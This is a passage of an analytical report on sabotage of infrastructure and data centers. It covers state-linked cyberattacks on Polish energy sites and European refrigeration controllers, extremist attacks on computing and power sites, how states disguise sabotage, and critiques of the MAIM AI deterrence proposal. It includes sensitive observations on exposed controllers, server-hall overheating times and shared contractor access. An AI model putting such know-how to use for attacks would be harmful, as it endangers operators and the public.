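IBTimes UK's *Russia Accused of Plotting Winter Blackout for 500,000 Europeans* reports that Britain later said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people, and that a senior Polish minister said the country had come very close to a blackout. CERT Polska's finding about the farms makes a national blackout look unlikely, and its figure of nearly half a million refers to heating customers. The governments may have had unpublished intelligence about the plants.

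CERT Polska found that the attackers had used much of the same network of hacked servers and routers as a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. In July 2026 the EU and Britain blamed the attack on the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia's cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026). But the Slovak security company ESET attributed it to Sandworm, a group that Western governments say is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. ESET had only moderate confidence in this, according to Poland Insight (2026), and CERT Polska considered the similarities with Sandworm too general to determine whether the group took part. Both attributions blame Russian intelligence, so the case against Russia is stronger than the case against either service.

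### The refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators and freezers at about 700 sites in France. Most were supermarkets, but the hackers also hit butchers, food factories and a slaughterhouse. Temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The French authorities counted at least 15 fires from overheated units. No one has published a reliable total for the losses. The supermarket chain Intermarché put its own losses at tens of millions of euros, while one supermarket owner gave Reuters a similar figure for the whole country.

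Three weeks later, in the early hours of 2 November, shops in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and several other countries had the same problem. Reuters' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that this second wave affected more than 100 establishments. That week hackers also raised the temperature limits in cold rooms of the French national blood service. Staff noticed in time to save the blood, according to NPR's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack on French* (2026).

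The attackers could reach the controllers directly over the internet without breaking into each shop's network, and many controllers were so old that no security update existed for them, the researcher Kevin Beaumont says in Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026). All 23 stores of the Swedish chain ICA hit in the second wave had connected their equipment outside the chain's central network. A week before that wave, the security company Forescout warned that other countries could be next. It had found nearly 13,000 exposed refrigeration systems in 99 countries, according to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*.

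Owners reacted quickly once the danger was obvious. By 5 November the number of exposed controllers of the affected types had fallen by 53%, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026). Nearly half were still online despite two waves of attacks and wide publicity.

### How strong is the case against Iran?

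On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. French cyber and intelligence agencies published a five-page report, and Paris prosecutors asked for international arrest warrants for the unit's head and two deputies. The agencies said the unit had also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

The published evidence consists of links to computers that the unit had used before, a similar pattern of intrusion, and traces of Farsi. Prosecutors also mentioned internet addresses of devices in Iran. The Farsi traces are the weakest evidence, because another attacker could plant them. The shared computers are better evidence, but outsiders can't check the match. Reuters could not establish exactly how France had reached its conclusion.

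Two other pieces of evidence support France's accusation. Microsoft had privately connected Iran to the October attack at least two weeks earlier, three people told Reuters. Shortly before the attack, a group called Cyber Isnaad Front released a propaganda video that included a taunt in French, as MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports. France says the unit uses this name as a cover. Iran denies involvement, but it was probably responsible for the attack.

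The French report does not cover the November wave, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026), and UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* says that nobody had attributed that wave. The attackers used the same method as before, but by then it was widely known to work, so Iran may have used it again or someone else may have copied it.

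### How fast a server hall heats up

A server hall heats up quickly when its cooling stops, because the servers themselves produce heat. In a hall with 1 megawatt of servers and 2,000 cubic meters of air, the air weighs about 2,400 kilograms, at 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter. Warming a kilogram of air by 1 °C takes about 1,000 joules, so warming all of it by 1 °C takes about 2.4 million joules. The servers release 1 million joules per second, enough to warm the air by about 0.4 °C a second.

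At that rate the hall would go from 25 to 45 °C in under a minute. The actual rise would be slower because the racks, walls and any coolant also absorb heat. The table includes the heat absorbed by the racks, assuming their metal takes up about 500 joules per kilogram per degree.

| What takes up the heat | Time to warm by 20 °C |
|---|---|
| The air alone | About 50 seconds |
| The air and 10 densely packed AI racks (15 tonnes) | About 3 minutes |
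| The air and 100 ordinary racks (100 tonnes) | About 17 minutes |

The last two figures overstate the operator's available time in one respect, because they are based on the metal warming as fast as the air. Walls and circulating coolant add some time. Either way, staff have minutes to respond, and less time in a hall built for AI.

Servers shut down automatically when they overheat, which limits the damage because they stop producing heat. A Russian data center supplier quoted by CNews says that in dense AI clusters the slightest cooling fault permanently destroys the servers. That is exaggerated, and the company sells protection against such faults. Prolonged heat can shorten the life of equipment, but the usual result is an outage. In July 2022, during record heat in London, cooling failed at data centers used by Google and Oracle, and both companies switched off machines to prevent damage.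 VentureBeat's *The cyber risks of overheating data centers* mentions similar failures as far away as Los Angeles.

One such shutdown would probably set an AI training run back by hours. An intruder who stayed hidden and caused a shutdown every few days would do more harm, though each attempt would give staff another chance to find him.

### Could it have happened without anyone knowing?

The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because operators rarely publish the full cause of an outage. Staff who see a hall overheat will also suspect a broken pump before an attack, as staff at the Polish heat plant did. An accident can just as easily be mistaken for an attack. In 2017 British Airways canceled more than 400 flights after a power surge at a data center. The company blamed human error. Computer Weekly said hackers could theoretically have caused the surge, but gave no evidence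 that they did.

A large data center is a much harder target than a supermarket freezer because it has spare cooling units and technicians on duty at night. But its control equipment can also outlast the maker's software support, and its contractors may connect from outside. If an operator uses the same controllers, or the same contractor's remote access, in several availability zones, those zones share a hidden weakness. An intruder who could reach the controls in all of them could make them fail together, despite the walls and distance between them.

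### Remote and physical sabotage compared

| | Remote attack on controls | Physical sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 700 sites in one night in France | Usually one site at a time; three Starlink sites in almost four weeks |
| Cost to the attacker | Low against exposed equipment, high against a defended site | Often a few thousand euros per recruit |
| Repair | Often hours or days | Hours for a cut land cable, many months for a building or a large transformer |
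| Attribution | Technical traces, but suspects who never enter the country | Cameras and arrests, but recruits who may not know their client |

How many sites a remote attacker can hit depends on how many share the same weakness. Shops across Europe had bought similar controllers and exposed them in the same way. Large data centers differ more from one another, so an attacker would have to do more work, either studying each one or finding a supplier that several share. Whoever attacked the smaller Polish plant spent a week in its network and caused a brief stoppage. An arsonist who can reach critical equipment needs less skill to do lasting damage.

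The biggest difference between remote attacks and physical sabotage is how long repairs take. Seven hacked stores of the Swedish chain Coop were soon running again with their refrigeration disconnected from the internet, according to HeadTopics' *European supermarkets hit by second wave of fridge cyberattacks across eight countries*. Arson on Berlin's power lines, by contrast, has caused blackouts lasting days. But remote attacks can also have lasting effects. The French attack started fires, some of the Polish devices never worked again, and TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026) mentions, without details, an attack that took a British power plant offline for several days in August 2026.

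Neither remote nor physical attacks are quicker to attribute. France accused Iran four weeks after the October attack, about as long as Germany took to blame Russia for the Leipzig drones. The EU and Britain took more than six months to attribute the Polish case. Police can arrest an arsonist and stop him from doing it again, but the three Iranians whom France wants are unlikely ever to stand trial in France, and they can keep working as long as they stay in Iran.

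## Extremists and lone attackers

People without government backing were attacking computer sites more than fifty years before the refrigerator hacks. Most were political extremists who saw computers as tools of war or control, and a few acted alone for their own reasons. In January 2026, arsonists who complained about AI's energy use blacked out part of Berlin for four days. A state that wants to hide its role in an attack could hire such people or imitate them.

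### From Wisconsin to Toulouse

Before dawn on 24 August 1970, four opponents of the Vietnam War set off a bomb beside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin. Their target was the Army Mathematics Research Center, which worked in the building under a contract with the US Army. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist who had nothing to do with the center, and injured three other people. It wrecked much of the physics department but did less damage to the center. Three of the bombers went to prison, and the FBI has never found the fourth.

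The center was more a workplace for mathematicians than a computing facility. But the bombers believed that a civilian institution that does calculations for an army is part of the war, and Russia now makes a similar argument about data centers in Kyiv.

Other protesters targeted computers directly. In May 1970 a group occupied New York University's Courant Institute and threatened to destroy a large computer belonging to the US Atomic Energy Commission. They demanded $100,000 to bail out a member of the Black Panthers, a militant Black organization. When they left, they tried to set the computer on fire, but staff arrived in time to save it.

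In Italy, the Red Brigades and smaller armed left-wing groups raided or burned computer centers of companies, universities and ministries between 1976 and 1978. The Red Brigades argued in a policy statement of February 1978 that multinational companies controlled the state, and they regarded computers as tools of repression. Late that year, attackers damaged the transport ministry's computer center in Rome, which held records of the country's vehicles and drivers. The government reportedly needed two years to work out who owned which car. That figure is hard to trace to an original source, but the work could well have taken a long time if the ministry had no second copy of its register.

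The French group CLODO, short for "committee for the liquidation or subversion of computers," specialized in computer targets. Starting in April 1980, it damaged the offices of several computer companies in and around Toulouse, and in 1983 it attacked a government computer center there. Nobody is known to have died in its attacks.

CLODO's members said in their first communiqué that they worked in data processing. They called the computer "the favorite tool of the dominant", used to exploit people, keep files on them and control them. In a 1983 interview with itself, the group said it wanted to remind people that computers are physical objects and that the powerful had turned them into instruments of domination. The police never caught anyone, so nobody can confirm that the members were computer workers. If they were, they could have used staff passes to get past guards.

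### The Nashville bombing

Early on Christmas morning 2020, Anthony Warner, a 63-year-old local man, blew up his motorhome outside an AT&T building in downtown Nashville, Tennessee. A recording had warned people to leave the street, and Warner was the only person who died. The building was a hub for phone and internet traffic. Like a data center, it had backup batteries and generators, but the explosion, the fire and the water used to fight it left the building without grid power or working generators. The batteries kept the equipment running for some hours. As they ran down, customers across Tennessee and in parts of Kentucky and Alabama lost phone and internet service.

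Many emergency call centers, some of them far from Nashville, stopped receiving 911 calls because the phone network routed those calls through the damaged building. Counties published ordinary phone numbers to call instead, but these were little help to people whose own phone service was out. Nashville's airport briefly halted flights because of the communications failure. AT&T restored most services within about three days with the help of portable generators.

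Warner's attack was the most disruptive on American communications in decades, but he may not have intended that disruption. The FBI concluded in March 2021 that he meant to kill himself, and that paranoia and belief in several eccentric conspiracy theories had contributed. It found no broader political motive and no specific grievance against people or organizations near the site, which would include AT&T. It did think he had chosen the place and time to make an impact while limiting injuries.

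In August 2019 Warner's girlfriend told the police that he was building bombs in the motorhome. Officers knocked at his door, got no answer and did not search the motorhome. Police get few such warnings about someone who belongs to no group and discusses his plans with hardly anyone.

### Seth Pendley's plot against Amazon

Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old from Wichita Falls, Texas, planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia and discussed his plans with several people. In January 2021 a member of the public reported his posts on a website for militia supporters. Pendley later told an FBI informant that he wanted to attack the data center. In April he met a man he thought was an explosives supplier. The man was an undercover FBI employee who gave him fake devices, and agents immediately arrested Pendley. He pleaded guilty in June 2021 to attempting to destroy a building with an explosive,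 and a federal judge sentenced him to ten years in prison that October.

According to the court documents, Pendley expected the attack to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He also believed the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers. He hoped the "oligarchy" he thought was running the United States would respond to the attack so harshly that ordinary Americans would rise up against it.

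The 70% figure resembles a popular claim that most of the world's internet traffic passes through northern Virginia. Even if that claim were true, the traffic would be spread across many buildings owned by different companies. A successful attack might have killed people in the building and interrupted some websites, but the internet would have kept running.

His second aim was less far-fetched, because a frightened government can overreact to an attack that does little damage. An operator can't count on good backup systems to deter attackers, since some don't know the backups exist and others don't care.

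### The Berlin blackouts

On 9 September 2025 arsonists attacked power lines in southeast Berlin, near the Adlershof technology park. About 50,000 households and businesses lost electricity, some for around 60 hours. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) puts the damage at up to €70 million.

The second attack, on Saturday 3 January 2026, was worse. In freezing weather, a fire destroyed power cables in the southwest of the city. It cut off around 45,000 households with about 100,000 people and more than 2,200 businesses, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026). The federal government later put the number of households at about 50,000 and said some customers had no power for up to 100 hours, Berliner Zeitung's *Kampf gegen den Kapitalismus* reports. The outage affected six hospitals and 74 care homes. Part of the district heating also failed because its hot-water pumps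 had no electricity.

The grid company reconnected 7,000 households on Sunday, but about 25,000 still had no power on Tuesday. It finished a temporary repair on Wednesday 7 January, by which time the power cut was the city's longest since 1945. Residents told The Irish Times that they had no mobile data and could not charge their phones (*Berlin power outages after left-wing anarchist attack on power cables*, 2026). One family's neighbors could not get into their own home because its smart system had stopped working.

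Reports on the blackout do not mention any data center failures. But many operators store less than 100 hours' worth of fuel, so a data center in the area might have depended on diesel deliveries through snowy streets without traffic lights. AI chips without backup power would have stood idle for up to four days.

An expert commission set up by Berlin called the January fire a terrorist attack and found the city unprepared for larger or longer emergencies, according to InternetUA.

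In October 2026 there was a third, much smaller fire, this time in a business park in the district of Marzahn.

| | September 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost power | About 50,000 households and businesses | 45,000 to 50,000 households and 2,200 businesses | 19 businesses |
| Longest outage | About 60 hours | About 100 hours | 106 minutes |
| Who claimed it | Anonymous anarchists | "Volcano Group" | "Children of Wrath" |
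| Target they named | Companies in the technology park | The fossil fuel industry | Technology companies whose products have military uses |
| Suspects | Four people | Identified, according to a press report, but not named | None identified |

### What the arsonists said about technology and AI

The people who claimed the September 2025 attack said they targeted the power lines to black out the technology park, because its companies worked in fields such as AI, robotics, space technology and weapons. They considered the effect on households acceptable.

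The January letter gave a different account. It claimed responsibility for sabotaging a gas-fired power station and said the target was the fossil fuel economy, not the electricity supply, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nach Angriff auf Stromnetz*. That is a strange defense, because the fire cut off power to tens of thousands of homes in midwinter. Berlin's interior minister accused the attackers of knowingly putting people at risk.

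The letter's writers objected to AI's energy use. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* quotes their complaint about its "insatiable" demand for power, and DCD's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026) reports that they also mentioned data centers. They criticized smartphones too, writing that people were burying themselves ever deeper in their screens.

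The letter claiming the January fire listed many complaints, and blacking out a residential part of Berlin does almost nothing to stop anyone from training a model, so the fire should not be called an attack on AI. But the letter gives sympathetic readers a reason to see data centers as targets, and left-wing extremists in the region have experience attacking companies through their power supply. A Volcano Group also claimed a March 2024 attack on a pylon near Tesla's factory outside Berlin, which stopped car production for a week.

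The October letter came closest to naming computing companies as the direct target. In it, the group that claimed the fire said it had deliberately cut off several technology companies, including makers of dual-use (civilian and military) products, according to dpa-AFX's *Berlin* (2026). The police at first saw no political motive, dpa-AFX's *Brandanschlag auf Stromleitungen* (2026) reported that day. By early November they had classed the fire as left-wing, according to the city government's answer to two members of parliament from the far-right party AfD, Kohler and Vallendar (2026), in *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*. The city government knew nothing about the group and had no evidence of a link to the Volcano Groups.

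The number of extremist crimes is a poor guide to this danger. German authorities recorded 1,184 left-wing extremist crimes connected with climate or the environment in 2023 and 165 in 2025, according to Berliner Zeitung, but both big blackouts came after most of that decline. A few people can do so much damage to a power grid that the danger could grow even while the total keeps falling.

### Who is the Volcano Group?

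Volcano Groups have claimed arson attacks in and around Berlin since 2011, often under the names of Icelandic volcanoes. The federal government knows of 13 attacks on the region's power equipment in that time. State and federal police and the domestic intelligence service considered the January letter credible, according to ZDFheute's *Stromnetz-Anschlag in Berlin*.

Within days, however, people online were speculating that Russian intelligence was behind the fire, as dpa-AFX's *Angriff auf Berliner Stromnetz* noted. Some thought clumsy passages in the letter read like a translation. In a second statement, the group dismissed the false-flag theory as "nothing more than an attempt to conceal one's own powerlessness", according to Brussels Signal's *German group that claimed to be behind Berlin blackout denies Russian involvement* (2026).

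In a third letter, people claiming to be the original group from 2011 distanced themselves from the January attack, according to The Left Berlin's *News from Berlin and Germany, 14th January 2026* (2026), which cites the newspaper taz. They said their 2011 attack had been directed against German military missions and the arms trade.

These letters do not necessarily contradict each other, because "Volcano Group" is probably a name used by various small groups, with no membership list and no one controlling who uses it. The people who set a fire in 2011 may have had nothing to do with the one in 2026. Their letter, if they wrote it, therefore does not show that a foreign state was involved.

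Federal prosecutors took over the January case after three days. They are investigating suspected sabotage, arson and membership in a terrorist organization. Berlin police had already collected several hundred hours of video and a few dozen tips, eight of which looked promising. In July 2026, Mandurino, citing the newspaper Welt am Sonntag, reported that federal police had identified suspects, but no details about them were available.

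Investigators have made more progress on the September fire. They are investigating four people aged 28 to 36 from the left-wing extremist scene. In March, police searched 17 homes and other premises in four places and seized phones and equipment for detecting hidden cameras and microphones. The equipment suggests that the people who had it expected surveillance, but it does not prove that they committed arson.

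### A shooting in Indianapolis

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, somebody fired at least a dozen shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the city council in Indianapolis. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers". Five days earlier a city commission had approved a plan by the developer Metrobloks for a $500 million data center in Gibson's district, which he supported. (Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* says that he voted for it, but the commission made the decision, not the council.)

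Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and received help from the FBI. They gave no details about a suspect or a motive, according to Wu in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’*. No arrest has been reported since. The note makes opposition to the project the obvious explanation, but until police identify the writer, they cannot tell whether that person was connected with the campaign against the data center or even lived in the city.

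The residents who opposed the project had done so lawfully for months. Their neighborhood had already suffered industrial pollution, including from a lead facility, and they feared that a data center would bring more harm. They filled the commission's meeting and lost the vote. Gibson distinguished them from the attacker. "It's okay to have disagreements," he said in WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, but it is never okay to threaten someone with violence.

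The wider movement against data centers is also engaged in ordinary politics. Opponents have packed town halls in several American states and asked for moratoriums, and on the day of the shooting Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most new data centers until November 2027. In Germany, activists met at a conference called Cables of Resistance to coordinate local protests, according to Netzpolitik's *Rechenzentren sind Vampire*. Such opposition has stopped or delayed far more data centers than any arsonist has. A security service that treated every objector as a possible saboteur would waste its time and lose the trust of people who might otherwise report a neighbor's threats.

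The industry is nevertheless worried. Bloomberg Government reports that the FBI has increased its contacts with data center operators, and that more than half of the professionals in a 2026 industry survey named people, inside or outside the company, as the biggest security risk. Guards at data centers don't protect councilors at home, however. A gunman could delay a data center before it is built by making officials afraid to approve it.

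### How a state could use or imitate extremists

Russia already recruits strangers for sabotage through messaging apps. Extremists would have some advantages over these recruits. They may work without pay because they believe in what they are doing, and the police and the press would readily accept their beliefs as the motive for an attack.

States have supported extremists before. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, gave new identities to ten former members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, and trained some of its active members. The group had its own aims and had begun its attacks without East German help. A state that supports such people can help them avoid arrest and become more skilled, but it gets no control over their choice of targets.

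A state can also pay people with no political motive to pose as activists. In December 2024 vandals disabled more than 270 cars in several German states and left stickers that showed the Green politician Robert Habeck and called on drivers to be greener. Many people blamed climate activists. Two months later Der Spiegel reported that investigators suspected a Russian operation had paid young men about €100 per car to stir up anger against the Greens before the federal election.

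In other cases a state invents the group itself. In 1957 a parcel bomb that appeared to come from German nationalists killed the wife of the senior French official in Strasbourg. More than ten years later, a defector from Czechoslovakia's intelligence service revealed that the service had sent the bomb to turn the French and the Germans against each other.

Recruits who don't know they are working for a foreign state are the hardest to detect. An intelligence officer can pose online as a fellow activist, praise someone's ideas and suggest a target. The recruit then acts out of conviction, writes a sincere letter claiming responsibility and, if arrested, honestly denies working for a foreign state.

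### What evidence would tell them apart

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A letter with details that only the attackers could know | The author was in contact with the attackers | A state that ordered the attack would know the same details |
| Suspects with a long history in an extremist scene | They had their own reasons to attack | Someone may have posed as a fellow activist to recruit them |
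| Payment for a particular attack | Somebody else wanted it done | Middlemen and cryptocurrency can hide who paid |
| Messages from before the attack | Who chose the target and the date | The suspects may have deleted them |
| The choice of target | Whether the attack served the cause in the letter | Extremists and a hostile state may both want to hit an arms supplier |
| Intercepted communications or a defector | Which service gave the order | Governments rarely publish them |

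The most visible evidence of who carried out an attack, such as a letter claiming responsibility, is often the least useful, because a competent state would fake it. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators start with a 10% chance that a state was behind an attack, and that a credible letter follows 90% of genuine extremist attacks and 70% of attacks that a state has disguised. Finding a letter then lowers the chance of state involvement only to about 8% (0.07 divided by 0.88).

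Suppose investigators instead find payments from a foreign handler, which would turn up in 60% of the state's attacks but only 1% of the others. The chance of state involvement rises from 10% to about 87% (0.06 divided by 0.069). Failing to find a payment is weaker evidence, since by the same figures investigators would find none in 40% of the state's attacks.

In a German case from September 2026, damage to power installations at first raised suspicions of foreign powers, but about a week later police arrested a 48-year-old German. Several units at coal-fired power stations had shut down, but the public had not lost power. taz's *Mutmaßlicher Stromnetz-Saboteur* reports that the man had sent letters to newspapers and the police calling electricity from fossil fuels a crime and, very unusually, giving his full name and address. After the arrest, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia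 said that everything pointed to a man acting alone, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026).

The people behind the Berlin fires gave the police far less help than that man did, but the public evidence still points to German extremists. The series of attacks began in 2011, long before Russia's current sabotage campaign, and the suspects in the September case come from the extremist scene. Nobody has published evidence of a payment or an order from abroad. A foreign recruiter could still have encouraged some of the attackers without their knowing who he was, and their messages would be the best place to look for signs of him. But in July 2026 the four suspects in the September case were asking a court to stop the police from examining their phones. If they win, prosecutors will have to return the phones and may not be able to use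 them as evidence.

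## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Governments might one day attack data centers to stop others from developing AI, which was mostly not the aim of the people who burned power cables in Berlin or the armies that hit data centers in Kyiv and the Gulf. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attacks meant to stop AI development could keep the peace between great powers. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google. Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025.

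### The argument for MAIM

The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state alone had it, that state might quickly invent weapons its rivals could not match, perhaps including a way to disable their nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises of peaceful use would not reassure rivals. A great power that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would therefore try to wreck the project before it succeeded.

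The paper arranges the possible attacks as a ladder, from the least to the most drastic:

| Step | What a state would do | A comparable real event |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Find out how far the rival has got | Routine between great powers |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoil the rival's work | Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupt a data center or its power supply | The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025, though no state admitted to it |
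| Strike | Destroy a data center with missiles or bombs | Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf |
| Wider hostilities | Attack targets that have nothing to do with AI | Ordinary war |

None of these events was an attempt to stop an AI project. The proposal uses "sabotage" for every kind of attack on an AI project, including a missile strike, which would be an act of war against a country at peace.

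If the United States and China each expect the other to sabotage any bid for dominance, neither has much reason to make one. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is already the default situation, because the largest data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. To make it more stable, the paper proposes that governments tell each other what they would respond to and how. It also suggests building data centers far from cities, accepting inspections, and not fortifying AI projects so heavily that only a war could stop them.

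In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney points out that the paper proposing this deterrence both predicts that great powers will behave this way and recommends that they should. A government could believe the prediction and still try to prevent that behavior. The authors deny that they are calling for attacks. But in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States must make its position on rivals' destabilizing AI projects clear, which amounts to advising it to make a threat.

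The premise is open to doubt. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford questions whether one country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do the research themselves. Even with a large lead, a country would find it hard to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch, enough to deter almost anyone. But MAIM depends on what governments fear, and they might fear a rival with superintelligent AI even if their own missiles were safe.

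### Seeing a rival's progress

Satellites can show a large data center under construction, but not what its chips are used for. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it hard to observe each other's progress reliably. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI. A foreign spy would usually know less than the developers.

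Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable state can spy on them. Both points have some merit, but under MAIM a government would attack based on its spies' reports, so mistakes would matter more.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a dangerous project, and that spies would detect such a project 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm that year is 4% (0.05 × 0.8), and the chance of a false one is 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1). About seven in ten alarms would therefore be false.

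Inspections would reduce the errors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat requires a red line that states can monitor, and they cannot monitor it until inspections have begun. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to attack any country that refused inspection, since a refusal is easy to observe. But it might then have to attack a country whose data centers were harmless and that refused only because it did not want foreign agents in them.

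### Choosing the moment to act

The main example of a red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a government could react. Developers also automate their research gradually, and no single step is likely to seem serious enough to justify a war.

Some critics think a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. If the critics are right, the red line is useless, because superintelligence would arrive before governments could check their intelligence reports and agree on a response.

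In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. No single moment would then give a state total dominance or justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, but governments often deter each other without saying exactly what would trigger a response.

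MAIM's proponents also argue that if talks fail, small early attacks would show a rival that it had crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even when nobody can tell who carried out an attack. A rival would not recognize an unexplained fault as a warning. An AI developer who blamed a contractor, as the operator of the hacked Polish heat and power plant did at first, would repair the machines and carry on.

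### Stopping the project

Sabotage can damage an AI project much more easily than it can stop one. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI expects them to notice interference and return to an earlier checkpoint, losing only some progress.

Stuxnet shows the limits of even a very sophisticated attack. The worm, discovered in 2010 and generally attributed to the United States and Israel, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI. Iran went on enriching uranium. If an attack disabled 11% of a country's AI chips for six months, the country would lose about three weeks' worth of computing (0.11 × 26 weeks). Reaching even that many chips might be difficult, because different companies run them on different equipment.

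Missiles could do more damage to each building, but there may be too many buildings to hit. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on huge data centers that are hard to put underground. Both may be right, because destroying a few sites could badly delay one company's next model, but stopping a national program would also require hitting the sites to which the company could move its work. Even a direct hit may not destroy the computers inside, since Yandex says its supercomputers survived the Ukrainian strikes.

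MIRI's author took part in tabletop exercises in which players acting as the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but never halted AI development in the games the author had seen, even when players used strikes. The author admits that the sample is small, and players in a game do not face real losses.

A threat of delay may be too weak to deter anyone. Critics at RAND pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 100 times the cost of its project. If it considers only the expected gain and loss, it will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 99% chance of succeeding. Real leaders are often more cautious, as MIRI grants, but they may also fear that a rival will win if they stop.

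An attacker could threaten further punishment, such as damage to factories or military bases, to change that calculation. This would be a stronger deterrent than sabotaging the AI project alone, but MIRI warns that it would be far more likely to start an uncontrolled conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend money and effort protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This more modest claim is easier to believe. But if both sides keep racing while they sabotage each other, deterrence has failed and the result is a long covert conflict.

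### The nuclear comparison and the risk of war

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the situation in which each of two nuclear powers would have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. During the Cold War, this meant that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could gain by striking first.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on both sides being ready to attack first, which MAD discourages. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with almost paranoid suspicion and may mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

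Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently and say they used the nuclear parallel mainly to help explain the idea. They consider American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program a closer comparison. Five months after they published that comparison, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iranian drones were hitting data centers in the Gulf. Years of sabotage and preemption had not prevented the war, whatever part the nuclear program played in starting it.

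Iran was also an easier case in two ways. Unlike China and Russia, it had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. And inspectors can estimate how close a country is to a bomb by measuring how highly it has enriched its uranium, but nobody has an equally good measure of how close an AI system is to giving its owner military dominance.

Protecting data centers could increase the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper, argues that if AI developers instead made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop them might be able to threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

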